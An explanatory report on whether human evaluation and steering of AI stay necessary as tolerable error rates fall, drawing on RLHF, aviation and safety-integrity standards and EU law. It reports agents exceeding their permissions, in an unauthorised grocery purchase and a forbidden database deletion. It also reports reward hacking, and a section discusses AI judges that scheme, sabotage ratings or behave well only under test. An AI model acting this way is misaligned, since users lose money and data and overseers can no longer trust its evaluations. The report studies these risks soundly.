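# Whether Human Evaluation and Feedback Remain Necessary as AI Reliability Requirements Rise

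## What people do in training and checking AI, and what is disputed

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on people's judgement to build the systems and to find out how well they work. In human evaluation, people judge whether a system's outputs or actions are right, in order to measure the system. Human feedback is judgement that developers use to train a system, such as a choice of the better of two answers. Once a system is in use, people also steer it, which means they direct, approve, interrupt or correct it while it works.

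Human evaluation and feedback take time and money, and the people who provide them make mistakes. Meanwhile, organisations are giving AI systems work in which mistakes do more harm. This lowers the tolerable error rate, which is the highest rate that those who bear or regulate the consequences will accept. A lower rate is also harder to demonstrate. Researchers disagree on whether people must keep judging, correcting and steering AI under these conditions, partly because they mean different things by "must".

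### Evaluation, feedback and steering

An assistant that handles insurance claims can be built on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The assistant reads a claim, compares it with the policy and proposes to pay or deny it. Insurers already use AI in this area. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health-policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 US states in which 84% of the responding health insurers used AI or machine learning. That figure covers many kinds of task, including disease management programmes, so it does not give the share of insurers that let AI decide claims.

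To evaluate the assistant, the insurer might give 1,000 of its decisions to experienced claims examiners and count how many they find wrong. This measures the errors they find without changing the assistant. For feedback, the developer might show the same examiners two draft decisions on one claim, ask which is better, and use thousands of such choices to change the model.

Steering changes what happens to a particular claim. For example, an examiner reads a proposed denial before it goes out and overrules it, or tells the assistant to ask the hospital for a missing record. According to Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, the phrase can mean that people give the instructions, that the system hands over control at key moments, or that people review the finished work. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, for example, gave the user control when a site asked for a password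 or payment details. Some states now require a handover in insurance. Since July 2026, Iowa has allowed AI to make the initial review of a request for prior authorisation (the insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether the plan covers it). A qualified human reviewer must still make any denial based on medical necessity, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

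Any of these jobs could end while the others continue. The developer could stop collecting human preferences and train on automatic signals, while examiners still sign every denial and auditors still mark a sample each quarter. The insurer could let the assistant settle claims alone but keep the quarterly audit. It could also have software do the audit but still have examiners sign the denials.

Discussions tend to treat steering, evaluation and feedback as one job because a single act can do several of them. An examiner who overrules a denial is steering. If the insurer counts her reversal towards an error rate, she has also evaluated the assistant, and if the developer trains on it, she has given feedback. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, note that training methods, safety filters and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models)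 all draw on human judgements, on the assumption that these give a valid signal when suitably combined. A flaw in the judgements can therefore affect both a system and the test meant to expose it.

### How a model learns from human feedback

After its initial training, a language model only continues the text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant in later training stages. The best known of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), who has released many models trained this way, describes the standard recipe in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI established that recipe in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

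The developer first trains the model on example questions with good answers, so that it learns to respond to requests. People then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each. For the claims assistant, a pair might be two letters explaining why a policy does not cover a burst pipe. Comparison suits this task because, as Jafari and colleagues explain, people can often recognise a good output even when nobody can write down a formula for one.

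A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every answer a single number, its score. In the usual formulation, the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the scores *a* and *b* of two answers A and B fixes the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A one-point lead means that about 73% of choices should go to A, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the choices that people made.

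In the last stage, the main model writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody reads most of these answers. The reward model, trained on a limited number of human choices, replaces a human judge at every step, which makes the method affordable.

The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. If the developer pushes too hard for a high score, the main model learns to produce answers that score well but that people would not prefer. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the main model close to its starting point. Some newer methods skip the reward model but still need the comparisons, because they learn from them directly.

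People may also prefer answers that are incorrect. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A person comparing two denial letters may choose the clearer and kinder one without noticing that it misreads an exclusion in the policy. In their statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call the feedback noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. Averaging over many people reduces the noise but cannot remove a mistake that most of them make.

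Two alternatives reduce the human share of the work. One is AI feedback, in which an AI judge, a model that grades or compares AI outputs, compares the answers instead of a person. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent.

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes, for example by checking whether code passes its tests or whether a final answer matches the known one. A program could check the claims assistant's proposed payment against a fixed schedule of benefits, but it could hardly check whether a denial letter is fair.

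### Error rates, nines and reference labels

An error rate is the share of uses, or of hours of operation, in which a system does something wrong. It means little unless one knows which uses or hours were counted. Suppose the assistant decides 10,000 claims, denies 1,000 of them, and gets 40 decisions wrong, of which 30 are denials. Its error rate is 0.4% across all claims and 3% across denials. An insurer could truthfully report the 0.4%, but the 3% is more useful to a patient whose claim was denied.

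Engineers describe high reliability by counting the nines in the percentage of correct results. Two nines means 99% correct, four nines means 99.99%, and each additional nine cuts errors by a factor of ten. An insurer that decides a million claims a year would make 10,000 wrong decisions at two nines and 100 at four.

Counting errors requires a reference label, the answer or verdict that testers treat as correct when they score a system or a judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used such labels to score an AI judge that checks facts. Carefully chosen human raters marked each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge's verdict matched the label on 87.7% of the sentences. If the labels are correct, its error rate is 12.3% per sentence, which falls short of even one nine (90%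 reliability).

Labels for insurance claims are no easier to get. A panel of examiners could supply them, at a cost. Appeals could supply others, since people in the United States with private health coverage can take a denial to a reviewer independent of their plan. But an error rate based on appeals alone would miss wrongful payments, which nobody appeals, and wrongful denials that patients don't appeal.

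### Four senses of "necessary"

The statement that people remain necessary can mean at least four things, and someone may accept one of them and reject another.

- Necessary for every output: a person must check each decision before it takes effect. In practice the rule often covers only the outputs that can do most harm. Illinois, as KFF reports, lets only a "clinical peer" deny a claim on grounds of medical necessity, while approvals need no such person. A New Jersey bill would extend the idea beyond health. According to Santiago (2026), in *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*, it would forbid insurers to let AI make the final decision to deny homeowner, auto and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.
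- Necessary for a sample: people must judge some outputs, enough to estimate the error rate and to notice when it rises. California requires insurers to assess such tools periodically and revise them for accuracy, a duty that an insurer could meet by having examiners mark a few hundred decisions at a time.
- Necessary for writing the standard: people must lay down what counts as a right decision, even if they never look at one. For the claims assistant this means the terms of cover, the criteria for medical necessity and the instructions to any AI judge.
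- Necessary for the final decision to deploy: a person must decide whether the assistant may handle real claims at all, and must answer for that decision. The evidence could come entirely from automatic tests.

The senses in which human judgement is needed differ greatly in how much time they require. At three minutes a claim, checking a million claims takes 50,000 hours, and checking a sample of 1,000 takes 50 hours. A committee may need some weeks to write a standard, however many claims there are. People who say human judgement is no longer needed usually hope to avoid the 50,000 hours of checking every claim.

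People can also move from one role to another as the technology changes. Jain and colleagues observe that a developer who trains models entirely on AI judges' verdicts may still use human input to train those judges and human judgements to evaluate them. Some developers go further and have the AI judge apply a constitution, a list of principles that people still write.

The state laws establish what an insurer must do, but not whether human review is needed in practice or whether the clinician who signs a denial catches the assistant's mistakes. She may over-rely on the assistant, accepting its verdict when she would have judged better without it. Utah's legislators seem to have had a similar risk in mind. From January 2027, the National Law Review reports, a person who denies prior authorisation on medical grounds must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation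 from another source.

### Three views and four questions

Jain and colleagues argue that human judgement remains necessary because AI systems may still have weaknesses that people do not share, human values keep changing, and a capable AI judge might sabotage the rating. They expect the form of the work to change. Instead of rating outputs, they think people might train and test AI judges or write the judges' rules.

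Others think automatic rewards and AI feedback can replace people in most or all of this work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect AI agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience, rather than from the human data, examples and preferences that today's models learn from.

One engineering view is that very low error rates come from the design of the whole system, and that more judgement, by people or by AI, adds little. The claims assistant would then need hard limits on what it may pay or refuse, an independent calculation of every sum, and a switch to manual handling whenever the checks give different results.

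People disagree on four questions. One is how to test whether a system meets a very low error rate, including how many trials that takes and who marks them. An insurer that wants evidence of 99.99% reliability can accept at most one wrong decision in 10,000, but the examiner who marks the test may well make mistakes more often than that.

Another disputed question is whether AI judges can replace human ones. The answer depends largely on correlated errors, which are errors that two systems or judges tend to make on the same cases. If the assistant and its AI judge both misread the same exclusion clause in an insurance policy, the judge will approve a mistaken denial of the claim.

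There is equal doubt about whether human judges can still assess the work of systems that know more than they do. Judges have difficulty even with much less capable systems. When Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts, agreement was poor, with reliability coefficients ranging from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where a bad response can do the most damage.

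Whether more capable systems need less steering in use may have no single answer, because the time available and the possible harm differ so much from one use to another. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in remarks reported by Axios that he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or that it should be kept out of intercepting incoming missiles, where the response must be very fast. He had no rule for cases between these two extremes.

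## How the tolerable error rate falls as consequences grow

If an insurer's assistant decides ten million claims a year with 99.99% accuracy, it gets 1,000 wrong. Some mistakes cost a policyholder a few dollars, and others delay surgery. To judge whether 1,000 is too many, the insurer has to know how much harm a wrong decision does and how often someone corrects it. It can also use those two figures to calculate the error rate the assistant must meet to keep harm within the limit people will accept.

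### From acceptable harm to an error rate

The expected harm in a year is the product of four quantities:

expected harm = N × e × u × h

Here N is the number of uses in a year, e is the error rate per use, u is the share of errors that nobody catches or undoes in time, and h is the average harm that such an uncorrected error does. If the people who bear or regulate the consequences will accept a total harm of at most H a year, the tolerable error rate follows by division:

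tolerable e = H / (N × u × h)

Suppose a company runs three AI systems. One drafts emails, one decides insurance claims, and one sets drug doses in hospitals. Each makes ten million decisions a year, and the company and its regulators will accept $1 million worth of harm a year from each. Putting a price on an injury is crude, but it gives the three cases a common unit.

| | Drafting emails | Deciding claims | Setting drug doses |
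|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm of an uncorrected error | $10 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of errors that nobody corrects | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Tolerable error rate per decision | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Errors a year at that rate | 1 million | 1,000 | 10 |

Most people read a draft before they send it, so the example assumes that they catch nine errors in ten. An error that slips through requires little more than an apology. Wrong decisions on claims do much more harm, and appeals reverse only half of them, so the tolerable rate is one in 10,000. That rate still leaves 500 wrong decisions standing each year. A wrong dose does a hundred times as much harm on average as a wrong claim decision. Hospital staff also catch half of the errors, so the tolerable rate is a hundred times lower, at one in a million.

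Designers often try to lower the share of uncorrected errors by adding a person who checks. But Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates hazardous industrial plants, typically assumes that an operator who must act to prevent an accident will fail to act correctly one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It considers that one in a hundred may be achievable where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

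On those figures, a human check adds one nine of reliability, or two at best. If pharmacists missed one wrong dose in ten instead of one in two, the tolerable error rate for the dosing system would rise from one in a million to one in 200,000. Even one in ten may be too optimistic, because plant operators usually get an alarm when something is wrong, while a pharmacist reading a plausible but mistaken dose does not.

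An average can also hide the worst cases, because a plain success rate counts every failure as one failed task, however much harm it does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on groceries without getting the required confirmation. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database although its instructions forbade such changes.

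According to Rabanser and colleagues, safety-critical industries assess the probability and the consequence of a failure separately. They may find a component that fails rarely but catastrophically less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly. The expected-harm formula does not reflect that preference, because a thousand losses of $1,000 and a single loss of $1 million give the same expected harm. A regulator who considers the single large loss worse has to set a lower tolerable error rate for it than the formula gives.

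The formula also makes the tolerable error rate fall as use grows. If hospitals double the number of doses the system sets and the acceptable total stays at $1 million, the error rate must halve, even though greater use has not raised the risk to each patient. A fair objection is that the benefits have doubled too. A regulator concerned with the individual patient would keep the same rate per dose, while one concerned with the yearly number of deaths would lower it as use grows.

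### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives them in its guidance for airplane manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The targets apply to failure conditions, which are states that one or more faults can put the airplane in, such as the loss of all flight controls. Manufacturers classify each condition by its effects, and the class determines the highest probability allowed for that condition.

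| Class of failure condition | Effect on passengers and others | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

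The acceptable probability falls by a factor of a hundred from each class to the next, and so by a factor of a million from minor to catastrophic. Conditions with no effect on safety have no limit. The FAA does not require a numerical analysis for minor conditions because it regards ordinary industry practice as good enough.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the 1960s and the supersonic airliner Concorde. British regulators estimated that severe accidents then happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in the airplane's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that system faults in a new design should cause no more than one such accident per ten million flight hours.

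Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the airplane together, which they found impractical. Instead, they assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the one-in-ten-million total, which is one in a billion.

The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the airplane as a whole. People lose this distinction when they shorten the target to one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The FAA also states that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. A fleet of 2,000 airplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 180 million hours. A single condition that just met the limit would be expected to occur 0.18 times in the life of the fleet, which fits the aim that it should never happen. A hundred such conditions would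 be expected to cause 18 accidents.

A manufacturer must do more than meet the number to satisfy the regulator. The design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculation that meets the one-in-a-billion limit is also not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because airplanes designed to both the figures and the fail-safe rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

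### Safety integrity levels, per demand and per hour

Many other industries use IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too far. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. In a draft of its first part, the IEC (1997) defined each level on two scales.

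| Level | Probability of failure each time someone or something calls on the system | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

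The per-demand scale is for systems that have to act only in an emergency, at most about once a year, such as the reactor shutdown system. The hourly scale is for systems that act more often or all the time, where a failure can cause harm at any moment.

The two columns differ by a factor of about 10,000 because a year has 8,760 hours. A shutdown system that faces one emergency a year and fails in one of every 10,000 emergencies will let through one accident in 10,000 years, or roughly one per 100 million hours. Anyone who reads a figure from the wrong column will misjudge the target by about four nines.

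Even careful accounts differ on SIL 4, the strictest level. Rabanser and colleagues give it as a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000, and an HSE guidance page gives 1 in a million per demand as the lowest probability anyone may claim. In the 1997 draft, the SIL 4 range goes down only to 1 in 100,000 per demand, which is also the lowest claim permitted. A reference table from the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the same range.

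Engineers derive the level they need much as they derive the tolerable error rate above. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the required probability of failure on demand depends on how often the system has to act and how often people will tolerate the hazard. Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once in ten years, and the operator and regulator will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most one of every 2,000 emergencies, which puts it in SIL 3.

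The IEC set its lowest figures, 1 in 100,000 per demand and 1 in a billion per hour, as the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time. A plant that needs a lower failure rate has to combine several systems, and its engineers may multiply the systems' failure probabilities only if the systems are sufficiently independent. By default, the systems must work in entirely different ways, use different kinds of equipment, be physically separate, and share no operating, maintenance or test procedures and no parts whose failure could disable them all. Otherwise the engineers must show by analysis that a joint failure is improbable enough. Two AI models trained on similar text and given the same instructions would have difficulty meeting these conditions.

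The standard also differs from an AI error rate because the IEC accepted that engineers can calculate reliability only for random hardware failures, such as a worn valve. For systematic faults, which include mistakes in design and software, they have to rely on qualitative methods and judgement. An assistant that misreads an exclusion clause the same way every time has a systematic fault. Counting its errors on a sample of claims gives an error rate for similar claims, and that rate may change as soon as the insurer rewrites its policies.

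Converting between the scales also shows why the unit of an error rate matters. If the claims assistant works around the clock, ten million decisions a year is about 1,140 an hour. At one error in 10,000 decisions, it makes a mistake roughly every nine hours, more than 10,000 times as often as the weakest level on the hourly scale allows. But a wrong claim decision seldom kills anyone, so comparing the rates is of little use without also comparing the harm.

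### How errors compound over many steps

The tolerable error rate also falls when a system does long tasks. To settle one claim, the assistant may have to find the right version of the policy, read the hospital's records, match treatments to codes, apply the deductible and write the letter. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

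| Success rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete the task 99% of the time, it can make only about one error in 10,000 steps. As a rule of thumb, a task ten times as long requires one-tenth the error rate per step to keep the same success rate.

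In a guest post for VentureBeat, the software engineer Nikhil Mungel considers a business that runs ten tasks a day, each with ten steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a task fails about once a day. At 99.99%, a task fails about once in 100 days, and he considers only this rate dependable enough for a large company.

Both of the formula's assumptions are often false. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of the errors and the system then redoes the step correctly. The error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. If the check catches 99% of the errors, the task succeeds 99% of the time. Long tasks are therefore feasible even with error-prone steps, if the errors are caught. A program can easily detect a missing date or a negative payment, but it probably won't detect that the assistant applied the wrong exclusion.

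Retrying helps only when the second attempt can go differently. It fixes a dropped connection, but a model that misunderstands a clause will tend to misunderstand it again. Mungel's design therefore passes a step to a person after several failed attempts, and he counts this handover as a completed task when he measures reliability. That is sensible for a business that wants no claim to get stuck, but a 99.9% completion rate might then include many claims that people settled.

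Dependence between errors can raise or lower the success rate. The exact chance that a task succeeds is the product of the chances that each step succeeds *given that all earlier steps did*. Suppose that one claim file in a hundred is illegible, and the assistant gets every step wrong on that file and every step right on the others. Its average success rate per step is 99%, but 99% of its tasks succeed, not the 37% given by pⁿ. When errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, pⁿ is too low.

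Clustering also has a drawback. Mungel warns that shared services, such as the login system or the database connection, will cause most failures unless engineers strengthen them, because one outage stops many tasks at once. The yearly number of errors may not rise, but hundreds of them occur on the same afternoon, and the staff who normally correct them cannot keep up. The share of uncorrected errors in the first formula therefore rises when there are the most errors to correct.

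### The "march of nines"

If tolerable error rates differ by several nines from one use to another, the effort needed for each nine matters a great deal. The most quoted estimate comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress in fields like self-driving is a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He said his team went through two or perhaps three nines in about five years at Tesla, with more still to go.

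Taken literally, this means that effort grows in proportion to the number of nines, while the error rate falls tenfold with each. In the earlier example, emails needed one nine, claims four and drug doses six. The dosing system would then take only six times as much work as the email system, although its error rate must be 100,000 times lower. Even so, a company that has built a convincing demonstration in a few months would have most of the work ahead of it.

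Karpathy was describing his experience and did not claim to have measured it. He did not define a unit of work, was unsure how many nines his team had gained, and drew on one kind of task. Mungel writes that each nine often takes comparable effort, but he is repeating Karpathy's claim and adds no measurements. There is reason to expect later nines to take more work, because engineers improve a system largely by finding its failures, and these become rarer with each nine. Finding 100 failures takes about 1,000 trials at 90% reliability and about a million at 99.99%. A company with many cars on the road can perhaps collect that many trials at little extra cost, but a hospital with one pharmacy cannot.

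Karpathy limited the claim to work where failure has serious consequences. He included production software, because one mistake could expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, but not casual programming with AI. Patel raised an objection others have made to the comparison with self-driving cars. Self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and on giving the car some common sense, which today's AI models already have to a degree. Bringing a model into a new field might then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

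Karpathy was not sure he agreed. He replied that language models are still fallible and have many gaps, and he had already remarked that general software engineering covers far more situations than driving. They disagree about how many nines of reliability a new system starts with. Measuring error rates year by year could settle this for a given field, but neither of them offered such figures.

### The human error rate and the cost of waiting

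Some people reject starting from an acceptable level of harm. They argue that people make mistakes too, so a machine need only match the person it replaces. Others go further and ask only whether using the machine does less harm than not using it.

The human error rate is a realistic standard because it compares the assistant with the people who would otherwise do the work. Suppose that the insurer's examiners wrongly decide 3% of claims and the assistant 2%. Over ten million claims a year, the assistant makes 200,000 errors instead of 300,000. Using the earlier figures for claims, the errors that go uncorrected do $200 million of harm instead of $300 million. A regulator who insisted on the $1 million limit would forbid the assistant and leave the decisions to the examiners, who do more harm. The aviation target is also partly based on existing performance, since the British regulators began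 with the airlines' actual accident rate and asked that new designs not exceed their systems' share of it.

The human error rate is hard to establish. Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake on average every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, but gave no source. The two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. The rate also depends on whether a mistake means a crash, an injury or a missed signal, and on whether the driver is an average one or a sober and experienced one.

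Two systems with the same error rate may do different amounts of harm. A hundred examiners make different mistakes, but an AI assistant may make the same mistake on every claim of a certain kind. AI systems also work faster. Patel noted that a coding agent that wrote as much code between mistakes as a person does in seven years would make its next mistake in far less than seven years, because it writes continuously. If low cost leads people to use AI systems more, the number of errors can rise even though the rate per use has fallen.

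Safety engineers often have good reason to ask for more than human performance. If an operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, a shutdown system that fails one time in twenty is better than the operator. But it is still in the lower half of the weakest safety integrity level, and an engineer protecting a dangerous reactor might need a system hundreds of times better. An explosion does the same damage whether the operator or the system fails, so outperforming the operator doesn't by itself make the system safe enough.

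People may also refuse to accept a machine that makes errors as often as a human does. A patient might forgive a tired doctor's slip but blame the same error by a machine on a company's decision to save money. This attitude lowers the tolerable error rate, even if the machine would do less harm overall.

The argument against waiting for a more reliable system is that the delay can cause more total harm than the system's errors. In the claims example, each year of waiting adds 100,000 wrong decisions. Going from 98% to 99.99% requires a little over two more nines. If these took five years, as a similar number did at Tesla, the delay would add 500,000 wrong decisions. Where nobody is available to do the work, the argument can justify a system that is worse than people. In a remote clinic without a doctor or pharmacist, a dosing system that errs once in 1,000 doses may save lives that would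 be lost under a limit of one error in a million.

The argument is weak because it compares the machine only with the present process. The insurer could also hire more examiners, or let them check the assistant's drafts, and if either gave an error rate of 1%, deploying the assistant alone at 2% would do harm. The calculation also requires measuring the assistant's error rate before deployment, and a developer keen to launch has an incentive to underestimate it. Waiting does the least harm where the present process works well, and there the argument leads to a stricter limit than the average human error rate.

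Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, one always on a recognisable group of tasks and the other unpredictably. An organisation using the first agent can give those tasks to people and deploy the agent on the rest, rather than withhold it entirely. If nearly all of the assistant's mistakes concerned experimental treatments, the insurer could send those claims to its examiners and let the assistant decide claims for burst pipes and broken windows, where its error rate would be much lower than 2%.

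## The view that human judgement stays necessary

The case for keeping people involved does not depend on their being more accurate than machines. In Google DeepMind's October 2025 fact-checking study, the AI judge matched the reference labels more often than the typical human rater did. Jain and colleagues still expect people to stay involved in developing AI systems, including superhuman ones, and give their reasons in the paper's closing discussion. Their experiments did not test this expectation.

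Their discussion is the main source for the arguments about preferences, changing values and trust. The argument that someone must be accountable for a decision comes mainly from law.

### People are the authority on what they want

If an insurer wants to know which of two letters its policyholders would rather receive, no outside fact could show that the policyholders are wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore regard human preferences as cases on which people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI system. A model's prediction is correct only if it matches what the person prefers, so however capable the model becomes, it can at best equal people on these cases.

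Policyholders' wishes do not settle most of an insurer's decisions, such as whether a policy covers burst pipes or whether a hospital billed for a treatment it never gave. The task in the Google DeepMind study, judging whether a sentence is factually accurate, does not depend on anyone's wishes either. The argument applies best to matters such as tone, fairness and how much risk people will accept. Acceptable risk includes the tolerable error rate, so people would have a say in the standard even if machines did all the checking.

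The definition also covers only the people whose preferences count. A rater the developer hires to compare letters is usually not a policyholder, so she has to guess what policyholders would like, and she can guess wrong.

The argument also does not show how many judgements a developer needs. If the insurer asks 1,000 randomly chosen policyholders which letter they prefer, the result will usually be within about three percentage points of the share among all policyholders. That margin is almost the same whether the insurer has 100,000 customers or ten million. People can therefore be the final authority on their preferences even if the insurer asks only a thousand of them. It has to ask everyone only if it wants to send each customer the letter that customer prefers.

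### Values change and new situations arise

Survey results go out of date. Jain and colleagues point out that human values keep changing, and they think an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation unless someone asks them. Old motor insurance claims, for instance, would give an assistant trained on them few clues about who people think should pay when a driverless taxi hits a parked car.

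In a guest post for VentureBeat, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, makes a similar argument about professional knowledge. The rules of Go never change and every game has a clear winner, so a program could reach superhuman strength by playing against itself. But in law, finance and medicine, people keep rewriting the rules. A legal strategy that worked in 2022 may fail after courts change their interpretation, and doctors may not learn for years whether a diagnosis was right. He concludes that people must keep evaluating the models to keep teaching them.

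Some evidence suggests that new questions are harder for models. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of AI models as stand-ins for survey respondents, describes a study by Kim and Lee. They trained a language model on several rounds of the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans' attitudes. The model predicted individual answers missing from the data well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey.

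One reply is that human raters do not report their own preferences reliably either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how consistently raters scored similar prompts in existing collections of human feedback. In one collection, PRISM, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated. In another, PluriHarms, the median rater did so on about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable because the prompts were not identical, but the inconsistency was typical among raters.

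Working conditions may make raters' choices less reliable. A communications expert who rated answers for a leading AI laboratory told the news site bianet that the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and that the grading criteria kept changing. This is one person's account, but someone working under such pressure may well choose an answer that she would reject on reflection. A model trained on thousands of choices might predict her considered preference better than her own hurried choice does.

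This reply is weaker when the developer wants to know about a particular person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) used data from 2,057 people who answered the same 49 questions twice, and measured how far each answer was from the question's average. About 55% of the variation in these differences was stable and specific to the person and the question, while 39% was noise, mostly from people answering differently the second time. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58% of the stable, specific part. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that did not see the earlier answers to those questions, recovered 10%.

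A stronger model might do better, and the study did not compare the model with hurried raters. Predictions of group opinion have problems too. *Probable but Not Valid* cites work on the World Values Survey in which language models' answers varied too little and their bias changed from topic to topic. A correction that worked on one topic might therefore not work on the next.

### An AI judge may be untrustworthy

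Jain and colleagues also warn that AI systems may become able to scheme, pursuing goals of their own while appearing to cooperate. A scheming judge could sabotage ratings by approving bad outputs, and the developer would then train the next model on its verdicts. People can also sabotage ratings, but organisations have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. A dishonest AI judge could also do more damage than a dishonest human one, because every copy of it could behave the same way.

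An honest AI judge can still have blind spots, which a model in training will tend to exploit for a higher score. If people and AI judges have different weaknesses, a bad output has to fool both to score well. Jain and colleagues add that an AI judge may do unexpectedly badly on certain problems even if it is better than people overall. They also suggest that people may be harder to fool in general, but they offer no measurement of this.

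Opponents of this view reply that AI judges can earn trust by passing tests, as human examiners do. An insurer could give the judge cases with known answers, plant mistakes in its ordinary work and compare its verdicts with those of a second judge built differently. As the judge's record grew, the insurer could let it decide more cases alone. A judge that had caught 9,900 of 10,000 planted mistakes would have a better-documented record than most human examiners.

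Testing works less well on a judge that schemes, because it may recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Planted mistakes help only as long as they look like real ones. Testing also requires known answers, which today come mostly from people. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think developers may need new ways to obtain them if the judges' ratings become as good as the experts'. Until then, testing the judge reduces human judging to a sample but does not end it.

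### Accountability and Article 14

One argument for keeping human judgement is that a person must take responsibility for a serious decision, even if a model is right more often than that person. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation, the patient needs someone who can explain the decision, reverse it and be held accountable for it. A model cannot be held accountable in this way, because a court cannot punish it and it has no professional licence to lose.

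The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that employers, schools, lenders and the police use. Under Article 14, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

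- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and detect malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

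Article 14 requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

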